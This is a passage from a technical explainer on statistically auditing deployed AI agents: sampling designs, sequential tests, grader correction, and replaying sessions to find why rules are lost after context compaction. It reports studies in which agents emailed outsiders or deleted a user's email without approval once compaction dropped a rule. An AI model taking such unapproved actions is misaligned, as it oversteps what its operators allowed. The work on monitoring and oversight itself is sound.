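
1 − (10/20) × (9/19) ≈ 76%

The 18 extra checks then find all the others. If there is instead one broken rule in each block, the first two checks in a block miss it 90% of the time, so the chance of finding at least one in the ten blocks is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

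The first stage looks almost as successful, but each widening now spends 18 checks on a block with no more broken rules in it.

| | Ten broken rules in one block | One broken rule in each block |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first stage finds a failure | 76% | 65% |
| More broken rules found by widening a block | 8 or 9 | 0 |
| Average number of checks in total | 34 | 38 |
| Average number of broken rules found | 7.6 | 1.0 |
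| Average found by the same number of purely random checks | 1.7 | 1.9 |

In the first case, widening finds more than four times as many broken rules as random checks do, and in the second it finds about half as many. Widening by topic is therefore better than random checks only when failures cluster by topic. If the ten broken rules came from one file but covered ten topics, the auditor would need to form the blocks by file.

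*Estimation of relative efficiency of adaptive cluster vs traditional sampling designs* (2013) applied adaptive cluster sampling to catches of thresher sharks off California. It found that the method's advantage over simple random sampling depends on how rare and how tightly clustered the cases being sought are, and on the condition that triggers wider sampling.

An auditor who doesn't know whether failures cluster can widen the check in two steps. If both rules sampled from a block fail, the auditor checks the whole block. If only one fails, the auditor checks four more rules from that block, and continues to the remaining 14 only if another fails. When all ten broken rules are in one block, this method still finds them all 74% of the time. When they are spread out, following up on an isolated failure takes 4 checks instead of 18.

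These figures get worse when violations are intermittent. If the assistant breaks each of the ten clustered rules only half the time, a first stage with one run per rule finds a failure 44% of the time, and testing each remaining rule once finds about half of the other broken ones. Testing each rule in the widened block several times would find more of them.

### Election audits

In a risk-limiting election audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result. They stop if the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence is inconclusive, they draw another sample and may end up counting every ballot by hand, according to the Carter Center, which publishes a guide to these audits. In the other methods, a failed check triggers widening, but here officials keep widening the sample unless they have enough evidence to stop.

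The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections* gives the example of a 5% limit, which means that if the reported winner is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

An auditor can use the same approach for an agent's past work. Suppose the operator claims that fewer than 5% of the assistant's outside emails last month lacked approval. With a 5% risk limit, the auditor can stop after reading 59 randomly chosen emails if all of them had approval. If one lacked approval, the auditor must read at least 34 more without finding another. The actual number is somewhat higher, to account for checking the results twice. If violations keep appearing, the auditor reads all of the month's outside emails.

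That full count establishes what happened last month, provided the log is complete and shows which emails had approval. The auditor can't do a full count of the assistant's future behavior. Even if the auditor tests all 200 rules, each test covers only a sample of what the assistant might do under that rule, and the next update can change that behavior.

Verified Voting (2022), a US election-security organization, points out that these audits check the result of a contest and don't focus on individual districts or machines. Similarly, an auditor who confirms that overall adherence is above 95% has not established adherence for any particular rule or sub-agent.

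### Failures that a few runs miss

An auditor can also widen the check to areas that passed the first stage. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested how to choose which passing prompts to run again. They gave two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark, and ran each prompt five times. In a separate test, they ran every prompt 150 times. A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe.

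| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers with 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers with 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that passed all 5 runs but failed in the 150 | 790 | 214 |

Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, but they missed about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and most of those that could make Gemma fail.

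Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a statistical model to predict failures from the wording of the prompts, using only the results of the five-run test. They used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five runs. The top tenth of this ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, while a random tenth would contain about 10%.

Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed is much simpler than training a model, and it did almost as well for Qwen. It found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.54 times for the trained model. For Gemma, the figures were 1.68 and 1.87. Choosing the longest prompts worked for Gemma but did worse than random choice for Qwen. An auditor of the office assistant could use the similarity method by rerunning the passed probes that most resemble the failed ones.

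About three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, which is one reason Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low score doesn't establish safety. The follow-up is also expensive, because running Qwen's top 493 prompts 150 times each takes 73,950 runs, compared with 28,470 for the entire first stage. A long agent session also costs far more to run than a single answer.

Grader errors may also have inflated the number of hidden failures. The judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers, and one false alarm in 150 runs was enough to count a prompt as failing. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that never produced an unsafe answer would still fail this test. Gemma's lower count suggests that the judge wrongly flagged its answers less often than that, but an auditor who repeats probes this many times should read the flagged runs.

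### Concentrating on failure-prone inputs

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used clustering to estimate very low failure rates with fewer tests. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Failures often centered on a single value. In one template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

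Their procedure is based on the cross-entropy method, which moves sampling toward failures in rounds:

1. It begins by sampling all values of each name and number equally.
2. After each round, it raises the chance of choosing values that appeared in failures.
3. After ten rounds, it mixes the result with a fixed share of uniform sampling, set at 10%, 30% or 50%.
4. It weights each result by its original chance of selection divided by its new chance, so that the heavy sampling of failures doesn't inflate the estimated rate.

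In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling for the same precision. Most gains were far smaller, though usually more than twofold. On another template, Gemini's errors were more spread out and the method saved almost nothing, with gains between 0.95 and 1.19. These are the best results across several sample sizes, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which size to choose.

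The record gain also depended on how Kim and colleagues defined a failure. They asked the model each question 16 times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong, which filtered out occasional mistakes. With four answers per question on the same template, the gain was at most 1.27. An auditor has to count single violations, because 15 correct runs don't undo one forbidden email sent by the office assistant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when single violations count.

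To use this approach on an agent, the auditor could build email probes from a template that varies the supplier, the urgency of the request, the number of earlier steps and whether a compaction has happened. The method would help if, for instance, most violations followed a compaction. An update could change which probes fail, so the auditor would have to learn the sampling pattern again for the new version.

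### Areas that look clean

An auditor who widens only after failures never looks again at areas where the first few checks happened to pass. In the ten-block example with all the broken rules together, the first stage misses the bad block 24% of the time, so the auditor doesn't widen the check and finds none of the ten broken rules. Widening can also concentrate checks where failures were first found, because every failure in the email rules leads to more checks of email rules.

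An auditor can keep a fixed share of the checks random, whatever the first stage finds. If the auditor reserves ten checks and uses one on another random rule in each block, the chance of missing the bad block falls from 24% to 11%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a focused search can keep much of its benefit with such a reserve. In their best case, the gain fell from 156 to 83 when the uniform share rose from 10% to 50%, and for many other combinations of model and template it hardly changed. The uniform share also limits the weights. With a 10% share, every input keeps at least a tenth of its original chance of selection, so no single failure can count as more than ten.

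*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides testing effort based on earlier results. The tool uses a language model to write test questions, either on topics unlike those already covered or as close variants of earlier questions. It favors lines of questioning that have produced many failures, but also gives extra weight to those it has rarely tried. Across 12 models and five benchmarks, the share of questions on new topics ranged from 27% to 82%, and Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between this share and the failure rate.

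ProbeLLM found a wider variety of failures than the existing benchmarks. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 121 failures from the benchmarks formed 4 groups of similar errors, while 108 from ProbeLLM formed 10. But a language model chose the new topics, so an auditor who wants to estimate a violation rate still needs a random sample. ProbeLLM's questions also had verifiable correct answers, which rules about an agent's manner often lack.

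A random reserve is better at finding a large group of broken rules than a single one. If the ten broken rules are spread across the ten blocks, the same ten reserved checks find another broken rule only about 40% of the time. If violating a rule would be intolerable, the auditor should include that rule in the first-stage sample every time rather than rely on the random reserve or the widening.

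## Drawing valid conclusions from a sample that grew

In the ten-block example, suppose all ten broken rules are in one block and the first stage finds a failure there. After 20 first-stage checks and 18 more in that block, the auditor has found 10 failures in 38 checks, a rate of 26%, although only 10 of the 200 rules, or 5%, are broken.

The figure is too high because the auditor made the 18 extra checks in the one block where failures are common. Widening can also make the figure too low. If each block contains one broken rule and the first stage finds one of them, the 18 extra checks all pass, and 1 failure in 38 checks gives a figure of 2.6%. Across all the first-stage samples the auditor might draw, the pooled figure averages about 20% when the failures share a block and about 2% when they are spread out.

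### Two ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from the first-stage sample alone. When the failures share a block, the 20 first-stage checks find zero, one or two of them, so the estimate is 0%, 5% or 10%. It averages exactly 5%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The operator can still use the 18 extra checks to identify which rules to fix, but not to estimate the rate.

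The other remedy uses all the checks and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A broken rule in the bad block enters the sample whenever the first stage finds any broken rule there, which happens 76% of the time. Each of the 10 failures therefore represents 1 / 0.763 = 1.31 broken rules:

estimated number of broken rules = 10 × 1.31 = 13.1, or 6.6% of 200

When the first stage misses the block, the estimate is zero, and the two outcomes again average 5%. The standard error falls to 2.8 points, a modest improvement for 18 checks. When the failures are spread out, the checks don't improve the estimate at all, because each broken rule then has a 10% chance of selection and counts as ten, which gives the same estimate as the first stage alone.

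Weighting also requires the auditor to fix the widening procedure in advance, because otherwise nobody can calculate the 76%. The calculation also depends on the number of broken rules in the block, which the auditor knows here only because they checked the whole block. If the assistant breaks a rule only some of the time, the chance of widening depends on violation rates that the auditor has to estimate.

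Using the full count for any widened block and the first-stage results for the others underestimates the failure rate on average. In the opening example, this method gives exactly 5%, but it gives zero whenever the first stage misses the bad block, so it averages 3.8%. When the failures are spread out, it averages only 0.5%. The estimate is too low because the full count corrects blocks that looked worse than they are, but nothing corrects for the failures missed in blocks that looked clean.

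### Repeated looks and many rules

Suppose the operator tolerates violations of the email rule on up to 5% of occasions, and the assistant is exactly at that limit. The auditor runs new probes every day for two weeks and tests each day's results at the 5% level, which means that a test of an acceptable assistant raises a false alarm 5% of the time. (The two 5% figures are unrelated.) The chance of at least one false alarm is:

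1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

If the auditor adds each day's probes to a running total and tests the total, the daily results overlap, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than if each day's probes were tested separately, but it still keeps growing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

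Testing many rules also causes false alarms, even if the auditor checks each rule only once. If the assistant's violation rate is exactly at the allowed limit for all 200 rules, and each test has the full 5% chance of a false alarm, about ten rules will fail by chance. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, leaving each rule a 0.025% chance of a false alarm. With 20 probes per rule, raising an alarm then takes seven violations instead of four. If the assistant breaks a rule 30% of the time, the chance of catching it falls from 89% to 39%.

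Retesting is often a better use of probes. The auditor can treat the first alarms as provisional and test each one again with new probes. If there were ten false alarms, retesting at the 5% level would leave an average of 0.5.

### A test that can stop at any time

Sequential statistics offers tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. In one such test, the auditor bets against the claim that the assistant violates the rule on at most 5% of occasions. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, multiplies it by 5.75 after each violation and by 0.75 after each pass, and raises the alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

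| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Pass | Violation | Pass | Violation | Pass | Pass | Violation |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 0.56 | 3.23 | 2.43 | 13.9 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 45.1 |

The alarm comes on the eighth probe. Two violations in the first three probes would also have been enough.

The multipliers come from comparing the 5% limit with a suspected violation rate, here 28.75%. A violation is 5.75 times as likely at the suspected rate as at the limit (28.75 / 5), and a pass is 0.75 times as likely (71.25 / 95). This test, called a likelihood ratio, is the simplest of those that Zhou and colleagues describe.

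The false-alarm guarantee follows from the average multiplier. If the true violation rate is exactly 5%, the average is:

0.05 × 5.75 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.2875 + 0.7125 = 1

At any lower rate it is below 1. So when an auditor bets against an acceptable assistant, the average final wealth is at most 1, whatever the stopping plan. Suppose the auditor stops on reaching 20, or gives up earlier, and let P be the chance of a false alarm. Runs that end in a false alarm contribute at least 20 × P to the average, and the other runs can't offset this because wealth never falls below zero. So 20 × P is at most 1, and P is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

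A test that allows early stopping has somewhat less power. In the table, the fixed-sample test uses 60 probes and raises the alarm if it finds seven or more violations, while the betting test uses up to 60 probes.

| True violation rate | Alarm from the fixed sample | Alarm from the bet | Average probes used by the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 59 |
| 15% | 82% | 59% | 38 |
| 30% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% | 12 |

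The bet detects a badly broken rule with a fifth of the probes but often misses a moderately broken one. Wealth tends to shrink when the violation rate is below about 14%, so an assistant that breaks the rule 10% of the time may never trigger the alarm. An auditor who wants to detect such rates should choose a lower suspected rate. With a suspected rate of 15%, the multipliers are 3 and about 0.89, and if the true rate is also 15%, the logarithm of wealth grows about four times as fast as with the original bet.

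To get an interval instead of an alarm, the auditor can run a separate bet against every possible violation rate and keep the rates whose bets have not reached 20. The remaining range is called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, it contains the true rate every time the auditor checks, so the auditor can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

### Choosing probes in light of earlier results

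The guarantee also holds when the auditor uses earlier results to choose the next probe, but an alarm then shows only that the rate of rule-breaking exceeds 5% on some kind of occasion. Suppose the assistant breaks the email rule on 4% of all occasions but 30% of the time after a compaction. An auditor who notices this and concentrates on compacted sessions will probably get an alarm, which is correct for those sessions even though the overall rate is below 5%. Zhou and colleagues stress that a freely chosen sample can't test average performance.

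They instead test the claim that a system has no "failure mode". They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and on which average performance falls below a threshold. In their experiments, a group had to make up at least 5% of inputs to count as large enough.

A second bet is against the auditor's own claim that the search will find a failure mode. If this bet succeeds, the system has passed that audit. The auditor must set a search budget first, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this claim can do better than chance before the budget is spent. A pass shows that the whole system is sound only if the search would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

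The first experiment tested simulated models that were weak in chemistry on 448 difficult science questions. The adaptive search retrained a predictor after each answer and used it to pick the next question. It found the weakness much more often than samples planned in advance, under which the faulty models often passed. An auditor who already knew the weak area needed only 15 to 25 questions. For the office assistant, that knowledge might come from a record of which rules have failed after past compactions.

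The second experiment used real errors from a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 fell below the 83% threshold. The search learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels. In both experiments, the most powerful adaptive test estimated the failure rate as it went and allowed for the time the search needs to find where failures concentrate.

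### Betting on many agents or rules at once

An operator with ten assistants may want one alarm for the whole group. The auditor can keep a separate wealth for each assistant and then combine them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares four ways to do this. The Bonferroni method raises the alarm when the largest wealth reaches 20 times the number of assistants, or 200 for ten assistants. The other three raise it when a combined score reaches 20. That score is the average of the wealths, their product, or a "balanced" score halfway between the average and the product.

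| Wealth of the ten assistants | Largest (alarm at 200) | Average | Product | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 300, nine at 0.5 | 300, alarm | 30.5, alarm | 0.6 | 15.5 |
| All ten at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 57.7, alarm | 29.6, alarm |

The average detects a single bad assistant, and never later than the Bonferroni method does. The product detects weak evidence spread over the whole group, but nine sound assistants can lower it enough to hide one bad one. The balanced score detects both kinds of problem with a short delay, because the average has to reach about 40 when the product is near zero.

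Bharti and colleagues confirmed this pattern by simulating 250 streams 1,000 times, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. When only a few streams were faulty (the paper gives both 1% and 5%), the product had raised no alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced score was about as fast as the average. When 75% were faulty, the product and the balanced score raised the alarm within about 50 steps, ahead of the average and the Bonferroni method. A test on a medical image classifier gave similar results. When it was noticeably biased on eight of ten groups of images, the product and the balanced score were fastest. After the researchers corrected its predictions on all but one group, the average and the Bonferroni method were fastest, with the balanced score close behind.

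A combined alarm means at least one stream has failed, but it doesn't show which. The Bonferroni method can identify it, because any assistant whose own wealth passes 200 has failed its test. The same method works for rules. With 200 rules, the threshold is 4,000. Each violation multiplies wealth by 5.75, so reaching that threshold takes about three more violations than would be needed if only one rule were tested.

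The product is valid only if the streams are independent. Suppose two assistants share a memory file and break the email rule on the same 5% of occasions. A joint violation multiplies the product by 5.75² = 33.1 and a joint pass multiplies it by 0.75² = 0.56, so the average multiplier is 2.2 and false alarms become very likely. The balanced score has the same weakness because it includes the product, but the average remains valid even when assistants fail together.

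### Correcting a model grader with chosen human labels

The same bias appears when a model grades every email and a person reviews only some of the verdicts. Suppose the grader flags 100 of 1,000 outside emails, and 40 of those are real violations. It misses another 20 among the 900 it passes, so the true rate is 6%. If a person reviews all 100 flagged emails and a random tenth of the rest, they find 40 + 2 = 42 violations in 190 reviews, or 22%.

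Reviewing more emails in the same way won't help. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that an unweighted average of selectively reviewed cases can stay biased however many cases people review. They also prove that more verdicts from a biased grader can't make up for having no human labels. Their remedy starts from the grader's verdicts and adds a weighted correction:

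estimated violations = grader's flags + sum over reviewed emails of (human verdict − grader's verdict) / chance of review

A verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so the grader's 100 flags add up to 100. Each of the 60 false flags subtracts 1, because the person reviewed every flagged email. Each of the 2 missed violations adds 10, because a passed email had a one-in-ten chance of review. The estimate is 100 − 60 + 20 = 60 violations, or 6%. Unlike the formula for grader errors, this one works even if sensitivity and specificity vary between emails. As with other weighted estimates, every email must have some chance of review, and very small chances make the result unstable.

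*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of correction with a confidence sequence. The method adapts its selection of items for human review during the audit, favoring those whose human label is hardest to predict from earlier labels. In a simulation, this required 10.4% fewer labels than choosing items at random. Choosing items on which the model graders were unsure worked no better than random choice, and choosing those on which they disagreed was much worse.

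Gao and colleagues also tested the method on three existing datasets. The table shows how many human labels it needed to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points.

| Quantity estimated | New method | Best competing method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model agrees with people's preferences between chatbot answers | 870 | 1,100 | 21% |
| Average political leaning of news articles | 483 | 566 | 15% |
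| Share of headlines containing misinformation | 616 | 742 | 17% |

The confidence sequences kept their 95% guarantee even in simulations where graders were biased or made highly correlated errors. Poor graders made the intervals wider but not invalid, because validity depends on the random choice of items to review.

A confidence sequence lets an auditor stop at any time, but it is wider than an ordinary interval. In the simulation, after 10,000 items and about 2,000 human labels, the confidence sequence was 5.4 points wide, while the method's ordinary interval, calculated once at the end, was 3.4 points wide. Interval width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so the confidence sequence would need about 2.5 times as many labels to be as narrow. The ordinary interval is the better choice for an auditor with a fixed budget and no intention of stopping early.

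An auditor can sometimes use one human label to grade several agents. If an operator is comparing three versions of the assistant on the same supplier request, a person has to decide only once whether that request needed approval. Ao and colleagues simulated a choice between three configurations, in which a human label cost ten times as much as running one configuration. Sharing labels reduced the average total cost from 5,145 to 4,585 when the configurations' results were independent, and from 5,176 to 2,287 when they were correlated. Running all three configurations on every case was slightly cheaper, at 4,316 and 2,245. The simulation assumed that the truth was one of three fully specified possibilities, and a real auditor would rarely know that much.

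### Using these methods on deployed agents

These experiments all graded separate items such as exam questions, medical images and headlines. An agent's work comes in long sessions, which makes several of the methods' assumptions harder to meet.

#### Dependent sessions

Suppose compaction removes the email rule from 5% of sessions, and the assistant always breaks the rule in those sessions and never in the others. Its overall violation rate is then exactly 5%. If the auditor runs ten probes per session and bets on each one, a single bad session among the first six is enough to raise the alarm, and there is a 26% chance of at least one. The 5% guarantee fails because once the assistant breaks the rule in a session, it is certain to break it on the next probe in that session.

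The auditor can restore the guarantee by placing one bet per session, with the multiplier:

0.75 + 5 × (share of the session's probes that were violations)

A clean session multiplies wealth by 0.75, a session with violations in three of its ten probes by 2.25, and a session with violations in all ten by 5.75. The average multiplier is 1 when the average share of violations is 5%, however closely related the probes within a session are. As with the design effect, the drawback is that ten probes from one session now count as a single bet. The sessions must still be independent, so a violation that leaves a misleading note in shared memory could still distort the result.

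#### Updates during the audit

Gao and colleagues assume the items come from a population that doesn't change. If the operator updates the model during an audit, the interval describes a blend of the old and new versions and may be wrong for both.

A bet against the 5% limit keeps its false-alarm guarantee through an update if both versions stay within the limit, but it may become almost useless for detecting violations by the new version. After 60 clean probes of the old version, wealth is about 0.00000003, and it would take 12 violations in a row to reach 20. Restarting at 1 after each update fixes this but brings back the problem of repeated looks, because every restart is a new test with its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

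As a compromise, the auditor can use the tests that Zhou and colleagues designed for late failures, which divide the initial wealth among several bets with different starting dates. If the auditor expects up to ten updates and reserves a tenth of the wealth for each, a new version that always breaks the rule triggers the alarm after four violations. The auditor still has to know when updates happen, so each probe's record should include the versions of the model, the instruction file and the surrounding software.

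#### Selection probabilities that nobody recorded

Auditors often read whatever looks suspicious, and afterwards nobody knows what chance the other sessions had of being read. Without those chances, the auditor can't weight the sessions to estimate the violation rate, and guessing them can make the estimate wrong. In the email example, if the person had reviewed a twentieth of the passed emails but the auditor assumed a tenth, the estimate would count only half of the violations the grader missed.

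Some conclusions remain valid even after the sample has grown. If the auditor drew the first-stage sample at random, that sample still gives an unbiased estimate. Confirmed violations also set a minimum, however they were found. An auditor who has found 10 broken rules in a set of 200 knows that at least 5% are broken. A betting alarm also works without selection probabilities, provided that the auditor chose each probe before seeing its result and counted every pass, but it supports only the narrower claim that some kind of occasion exceeds the limit.

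Recording each session's probability of review takes little work if the auditor starts early. Before deciding whether to read a session, the auditor writes down its probability, such as 100% after a complaint and 10% otherwise, and then draws a random number to make the choice. The auditor can change the probabilities as results come in, as long as each one is recorded before the draw and none is zero.

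## Finding out whether the context caused the failure

Suppose the audit finds that the office assistant emails outsiders without approval in 4% of probes in a fresh session and in 30% of the same probes late in the week. The difference, its retention loss, shows that something about the later context makes the assistant less likely to follow the rule, but the remedy depends on the cause. Reloading the instruction file helps if the rule has disappeared from the context, but may do nothing if another instruction contradicts it.

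The auditor has five explanations to choose between:

- The software never loaded the rule in that session.
- Compaction dropped the rule.
- The rule is in the context, but far back in a long history.
- Something else in the context contradicts the rule.
- The rule is in the context and nothing contradicts it, but the agent doesn't apply it.

The auditor can narrow the list of possible causes with little effort by searching the saved context for the rule, both at the start of the session and at the moment of the violation. If the rule was there at the start and missing later, compaction probably dropped it. But that doesn't prove the missing rule caused the email, because the assistant breaks the rule 4% of the time even when it is freshly loaded. To test the cause, the auditor has to replay the session with one thing changed.

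### A replay for each explanation

The table shows how four different changes should affect the violation rate if only one explanation is true.

| Explanation | Use the full history instead of the summary | Insert the rule where it should have been | Cut irrelevant text between the rule and the request | Delete the contradicting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never loaded | No change | Fewer violations | No change | No change |
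| Dropped by compaction | Fewer violations | Fewer violations | No change | No change |
| Far back in the history | No change | No change | Fewer violations | No change |
| Contradicted | No change | No change | No change | Fewer violations |
| Present but not applied | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Any two explanations differ in at least one column, so the four replays together distinguish them all. For example, inserting the rule far back in the context should help if the rule was never loaded, but should add little if a copy was already there.

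An auditor who suspects that a summary dropped a rule can insert only that rule into the summary and check whether violations fall. Using the full history instead would restore everything else the summary left out, so a drop in violations wouldn't show that the rule itself made the difference. If the auditor suspects that the rule was too far from the request, they can cut the text in between, which changes the distance without adding a reminder. Moving the rule next to the request also acts as a reminder, which could help an agent that was ignoring a nearby rule.

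The last explanation is the hardest to establish because the auditor reaches it by elimination, and a fifth cause that nobody thought of would produce the same unchanged results.

### Running the replay

The auditor first restores the session, including the mailbox, files and saved notes, to the point just before the violation, and continues it several times without changing anything. The auditor then changes one thing, continues from the same point the same number of times, and compares the two violation rates.

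The unchanged runs matter because agents behave differently from run to run. Suppose the auditor puts the email rule back and the assistant breaks it in 1 of 10 replays. If the assistant also breaks it in only 1 of 10 unchanged replays, there is no evidence that restoring the rule helped, and the original violation was mostly bad luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, includes this control as a "paired placebo". It replaces one of the agent's actions and lets the agent continue, then replays the original action from the same point and subtracts the second result from the first. Before changing anything, it also repeats every recorded action and checks that the environment returns identical responses.

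If only the next decision matters, the auditor can save effort by ending each run after that decision. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, hold everything before a decision fixed, edit the text the model sees, and compare repeated samples of that decision with and without the edit. They sort information failures into missing, degraded, buried and polluted, which roughly match the explanations above. "Degraded" is a useful addition because a summary can keep a rule but garble it, for instance by turning "never without approval" into "check with a manager where possible".

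A saved session may omit something that affects how the session continues. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed program in place of a model. Restored copies of the same state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

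Comparing copies with each other would therefore have missed the fault, and so would checking final scores, which never differed. Nobody has measured whether such mismatches change a model's behavior. If the model runs on a provider's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, and the auditor can then only check whether unchanged replays produce violations about as often as the live sessions did.

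The auditor also has to choose where to restart the run. If the assistant has already written to the supplier twice that morning, putting the rule back creates an odd situation in which the rule is present but the mailbox already contains emails that break it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before the first of those emails if the auditor wants to measure the full effect of losing the rule.

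### Rules that disappear in compaction

The evidence about compaction is more complete than the evidence about the other four explanations. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule, had them do a series of harmless tasks, and then asked them to do something that would break the rule. Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as the office assistant's ban on outside email. The other four were safety norms that models often observe without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked each agent's final action for the forbidden effect.

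Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models under seven conditions, which makes 189 episodes per condition. These are the four conditions that bear on the cause:

| Condition | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| No rule | 47% |
| Rule in the full context | 0% |
| Rule in the context, then compaction | 30% |
| Rule inserted again after compaction | 0% |

The violation rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. DeepSeek's rate was only 37% when it had never received the rules, and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But with 27 episodes per model and condition, the difference is between 16 violations and 10, which chance could easily produce.

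For five of the models, Chen then had a language model judge whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Some of these episodes used material Chen had tampered with, but the split was almost the same, 0% and 40%, in 81 compaction episodes graded by a majority of three judges.

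This split is only a correlation. Summaries might keep a rule more often in tasks where agents are less likely to break it anyway. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly for GLM-5.1. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the failures, at least at that modest length.

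Compaction raised the violation rate for company policies by 50 percentage points on average, and by 62 for the email ban, compared with 6 for the safety norms. The effect also depended on how a rule entered the context. In tests with three models, compaction had no effect on rules in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in saved memory and 33 for rules in a tool's output. An auditor who has recorded where each rule comes from can therefore tell which rules compaction is most likely to have affected.

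Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure isn't an estimate for deployed agents. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary summaries by stronger models on long programming tasks. Each task came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Many rules exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover them from files on disk as it can its progress.

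#### When restoring the rule is not enough

Restoring a rule does not always work as well as it did in Chen's experiment. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the inbox incident that Summer Yue reported, using an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b and was instructed not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted email before compaction, but it deleted email without approval in 30 of them afterwards. When the user's next message restated the instruction, with the same summary and mailbox, the agent still did so in 13.

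The missing instruction therefore accounts for about 17 of the 30 sessions. A likely reason for the rest is that the summary also changed the task. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the task changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email. Replaying the sessions with a corrected task description, with and without the instruction, could test this.

Wang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much of a rule's effect survives compaction:

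effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the rule) / (compliance with the rule restored − compliance without the rule)

With Chen's pooled figures, this is (70% − 53%) / (100% − 53%), or 36%, so compaction had removed nearly two-thirds of the rules' effect. The 30% violation rate alone doesn't measure that loss.

#### The summarizing model and the acting model

When the same model writes the summary and then acts on it, a violation could come from a poor summary or from an agent that handles a missing rule badly. Chen separated these causes by having each of three models act on its own summaries and on those written by the other two, with 15 runs per combination on the five company policies.

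| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Every agent did well with GLM's summaries, but GLM broke the rules in 53% of runs when it used summaries it hadn't written. GLM's good record in the main experiment therefore came from the way it summarizes.

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent, which slightly overstates the result. The violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% across summarizers (averaged over agents) and from 29% to 56% across agents (averaged over summarizers). The choice of agent matters most with DeepSeek's summaries, where Claude broke the rules in 5 of 15 runs and DeepSeek in 14 of 15. Changing the summarizer is the better first fix, but changing the agent would also help.

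### Rules that stay in the context

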